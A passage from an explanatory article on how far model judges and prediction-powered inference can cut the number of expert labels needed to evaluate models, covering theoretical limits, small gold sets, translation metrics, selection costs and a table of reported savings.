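All four judges agree with the experts on 90% of answers, including the last one, which accepts every answer. So a high agreement rate is not evidence of a saving. Dorner and colleagues prove that at any agreement rate from 50% to just under 100%, a judge can save nothing, even if its average verdict is exactly right.

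The saving almost disappears when the new model correctly answers every question the judge does, plus some that the judge gets wrong. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers, and the judge answers each one and marks the new model right whenever their answers match. The judge gets 80% of the questions right, and the new model gets those and another 10% right. Whenever their answers differ, the new model is right, so every rejection is a mistake. With this judge, 500 expert labels are only as useful as about 506 would be without it. The multiplier in such cases can't exceed 1.125.

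Used alone, this judge would also rank models in the wrong order. An even better model that got 95% of the questions right would match the judge on only 85% of them, while the weaker model would match it on 90%, so the better model would score lower.

Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible multiplier on three benchmarks, using models from 2023 and 2024. It exceeded two only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. It stayed below two even in some cases where the judge was the better model, such as GPT-4 judging Llama 3 70B. In the earlier PPI studies they reviewed, the effective sample size rarely grew by more than 50%.

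### When the limit does not apply

The limit is higher if the judge is better than the model it grades. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, with ε no greater than 1, the multiplier can be as high as 2/ε. A judge that makes a quarter as many mistakes could in principle make each expert label worth eight. This is why PPI made 500 expert labels worth about 2,240 in the invented pool, where half of the answers were unacceptable but the judge mislabelled only 4.8% of all answers.

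Judges are therefore most useful for grading weaker models, such as a small one that a developer wants to deploy because it is cheap to run. They can also help with stronger models if judging is much easier than answering, or if the team has enough data to train a specialised judge.

A team can also exceed the limit by not labelling at random. With the judge that catches 90 wrong answers and rejects 90 right ones, half of the 180 rejected answers are wrong, but only 10 of the 820 accepted answers are. If the team runs a stratified audit that splits its labels equally between the two groups, 500 labels are worth about 1,390, compared with 820 under random labelling.

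Grouping questions by subject seems to help less. Dorner and colleagues split MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, into its 57 subjects and calculated the multiplier within each. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the multiplier stayed below two in every subject. When those two models judged GPT-4, the multiplier exceeded two in only six subjects with one judge and one subject with the other.

Asking the judge for a probability instead of a yes or no preserves more information, and in a test on MMLU it always increased the saving. However, the multiplier stayed below two for models about as good as the judge or better. Dorner and colleagues prove that the same limit applies to PPI with probabilities, under a similar condition on the judge's accuracy.

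### When a small gold set removes the gain

These limits assume the best possible weight for the judge's labels, but a small gold set gives only a rough estimate of that weight. If the judge is useless, the best weight is zero, but the estimated weight will usually be slightly above or below zero by chance, so the judge's labels will add noise.

Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated how much this costs when a team estimates an average and has unlimited model labels. If human and model labels follow a bell curve, PPI++ is more precise than n human labels alone only if the correlation between the two is above

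1 / √(n − 2)

The usual version of PPI++ uses the same labels to set the weight and to estimate the average. For most other kinds of data, this slightly biases the estimate. Cross-fitting avoids the bias by splitting the human labels in half, using each half to set the weight for the other, and averaging the two results. However, it needs a higher correlation, above 1 / √(n/2 − 2):

| Human labels | Correlation needed, usual version | Correlation needed, cross-fitting |
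|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 500 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

With 500 expert labels, almost any judge worth using would pass. Even a completely useless judge would increase the variance by only 0.4% with cross-fitting, compared with 11% if the team had 20 labels.

In a test on real protein data with a correlation of 0.81, cross-fitting needed about 20 labels before it helped, rather than the eight predicted by the formula. The usual version helped from about 10 labels, but its intervals were too narrow. With 20 labels, they contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from human labels alone. Mani and colleagues show that the standard formula always gives a narrower interval than human labels alone, even when the estimate is less precise.

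With few human labels, the standard prediction-powered inference (PPI) test can make two equally good systems look different. Gao and colleagues simulated comparisons of equally good systems with 20 human labels and a correlation of 0.7 between the human and automatic score differences. The test should have wrongly found one system better in 5% of runs, but it did so in 10% to 12%. A permutation test, which compares the observed result with results after randomly swapping the two systems' scores, kept the rate at about 5%. The permutation test is safer when there are very few human labels, although it is less likely to detect a real difference.

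### Savings from translation metrics

Gao and colleagues also measured how closely automatic metrics track human scores in six datasets from a machine translation competition, each with 25 to 35 metrics. The correlation between human and automatic score differences, averaged over metrics and pairs of systems, ranged from 0.17 to 0.25 across the datasets.

The share of human labels that PPI saves is roughly the square of that correlation, or only 3% to 6%. The average saving across metrics is somewhat higher, because squaring gives more weight to the metrics with the highest correlations. The metrics correlated better with human scores of individual translations, at 0.27 to 0.43, but those correlations don't determine the saving when a team compares two systems.

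MetricX, a neural network trained to predict human scores, narrowed the intervals much more than BLEU, an older metric that counts the words and phrases a translation shares with a reference. Gao and colleagues also tested GEMBA, a metric based on a language model. Its 95% intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time without human scores, but about 95% of the time with PPI, which still gave narrower intervals than human scores alone.

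How a team assigns work to its raters can save more scores than a typical metric does. Having raters score two systems on the same sentences requires no model, and scoring the systems on different sentences took between 16% and 181% more scores on average to reach the same precision.

### Leaving out misleading model labels

A correlation can be weak over a whole pool but strong in part of it. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, propose filtered PPI, which uses model labels only where they are informative.

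In the paper's main example, the team knows some feature x of every item, and the human score is x plus random noise. The model's prediction is high when x is far from average in either direction and low when x is near average. The prediction rises with the human score among items with above-average x and falls among the others. These patterns cancel out, so the overall correlation is zero and PPI++ gives the model's predictions no weight. If the team uses the predictions only for items with above-average x, the variance falls by as much as 16%. The estimate stays unbiased because the team applies the same filter to items with and without human labels.

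But the predictions this filter discards are also informative, because they are reliably wrong. Giving them a separate, negative weight would double the reduction to as much as 32%. Filtering makes more sense where the model's labels are mostly noise.

Xu and Sun also report a large saving in a language model evaluation, and they prove that the method can find the informative region when there is enough data. This may still be difficult for a team with a small gold set, because the team has to learn from a few labels where the model is informative and how much weight to give it.

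### The break-even rule

When a team chooses labels for training or correction, selection is worth paying for if

labels saved × price of a label > cost of selection

Suppose that selection reduces the number of labels a team needs from 1,000 to 500, and costs $5,000 in computing and engineers' time:

| Price of a label | Saved on labels | Net gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $250 | −$4,750 |
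| $7.50 | $3,750 | −$1,250 |
| $10 | $5,000 | $0 |
| $50 | $25,000 | +$20,000 |
| $86 | $43,000 | +$38,000 |

Selection isn't worth the cost here for labels from ordinary annotators. It loses money even on five-minute expert judgements at $7.50 each, unless the team needs many more labels or can reuse the system on other datasets. If selection still cost $5,000 and cut the number of expert labels needed from 10,000 to 5,000, the team would save $32,500 overall.

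Computing the scores is often a small part of the cost. Even the 20.2-fold overhead in the test by Oh and colleagues came to only about three minutes per cycle. Producing the pool of answers can be more expensive. Melikidze and colleagues had 30 models answer every prompt but used only two of the answers. Choosing two models at random would have required only two answers per prompt.

The other costs depend on how the experts work. They may have to wait while the team retrains the model between rounds. The items that confuse a model may also take experts longer. And if the team labels only the items with the highest scores, it has to buy a separate random sample to measure the quality of the pool, which random selection would have provided anyway. In the $50 example, plausible figures for these costs quickly use up the gain of $20,000:

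| Additional cost | Amount | Gain left |
|---|---|---|
| Ten experts wait one paid eight-hour day at $90 an hour | $7,200 | $12,800 |
| The team buys 200 random labels to measure quality | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Each chosen item takes 50% longer | $12,500 | $7,500 |
| All three | $29,700 | −$9,700 |

Some of these costs are avoidable. Experts can work on another project while the model retrains, and a team that knows each item's probability of being selected can use the same labels to measure quality. The team can't avoid the extra time experts spend on difficult items. If each chosen item took 80% longer, the gain would disappear even without the other two costs.

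The team also doesn't know in advance whether selection will halve the number of labels. If it saved only 10%, or 100 labels, each label would have to cost more than $50 for the savings to exceed the $5,000.

PPI has a much lower break-even point because it needs no retraining and no search for the right items. At a cent each, 10,000 model labels cost $100. If they reduce the number of expert labels needed even slightly, from 500 to 450, the team saves $375 at $7.50 a label, which more than covers that cost. At $0.50 a label, the team would save only $25 and would do better to buy more human labels.

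### Reported savings side by side

How large a saving looks depends heavily on the baseline. A method that needs only 6% of the labels in a fully labelled dataset may save much less, or nothing, compared with random sampling, because a small random sample might also have been enough. In the last three rows, people labelled a random sample and the researchers used model predictions to reduce the number of labels needed, so these results do not test selection.

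| Study | Reported saving | Compared with | Source of the labels | Random-selection control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis and Gale | Up to 500 times fewer labels | Random news titles | Existing news categories | Yes |
| Krause and Chang | 220 to 400 times fewer training labels | About 100,000 crowdworker labels | Experts | No |
| Melikidze and colleagues | 6 to 12 times fewer pairs for fine-tuning | 60,000 random pairs | Model | Yes |
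| Asghari and colleagues | 10 times fewer labels | Random pairs from the starting model | Model simulating people | Yes, but with no separate figure |
| Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues | 93% to 94% fewer human labels | Human labels on every pair | People, with edits by a reward model | Yes, but with a simpler training procedure |
| Wang, Lu and colleagues | 80% fewer correct labels, for scores 1 to 4 points lower | Correct labels on every problem | Answer key | Yes |
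| Candès and colleagues | 14% to 60% fewer expert labels | Expert labels on every item | Existing datasets | No |
| Berrada and colleagues | 32% lower error from the same number of labels | Random test examples | Existing datasets | Yes |
| Liu, Liu and colleagues | 15% to 28% fewer labels | Random test questions | Answer key | Yes |
| Ye and colleagues | 48% to 54% fewer labels | Average of human ratings | Professional wine critics | Not applicable |
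| Arawjo | 36% fewer labels | Human scores alone | Trained essay raters | Not applicable |
| Gao and colleagues | Roughly 3% to 6% fewer labels for an average metric | Human scores alone | People | Not applicable |
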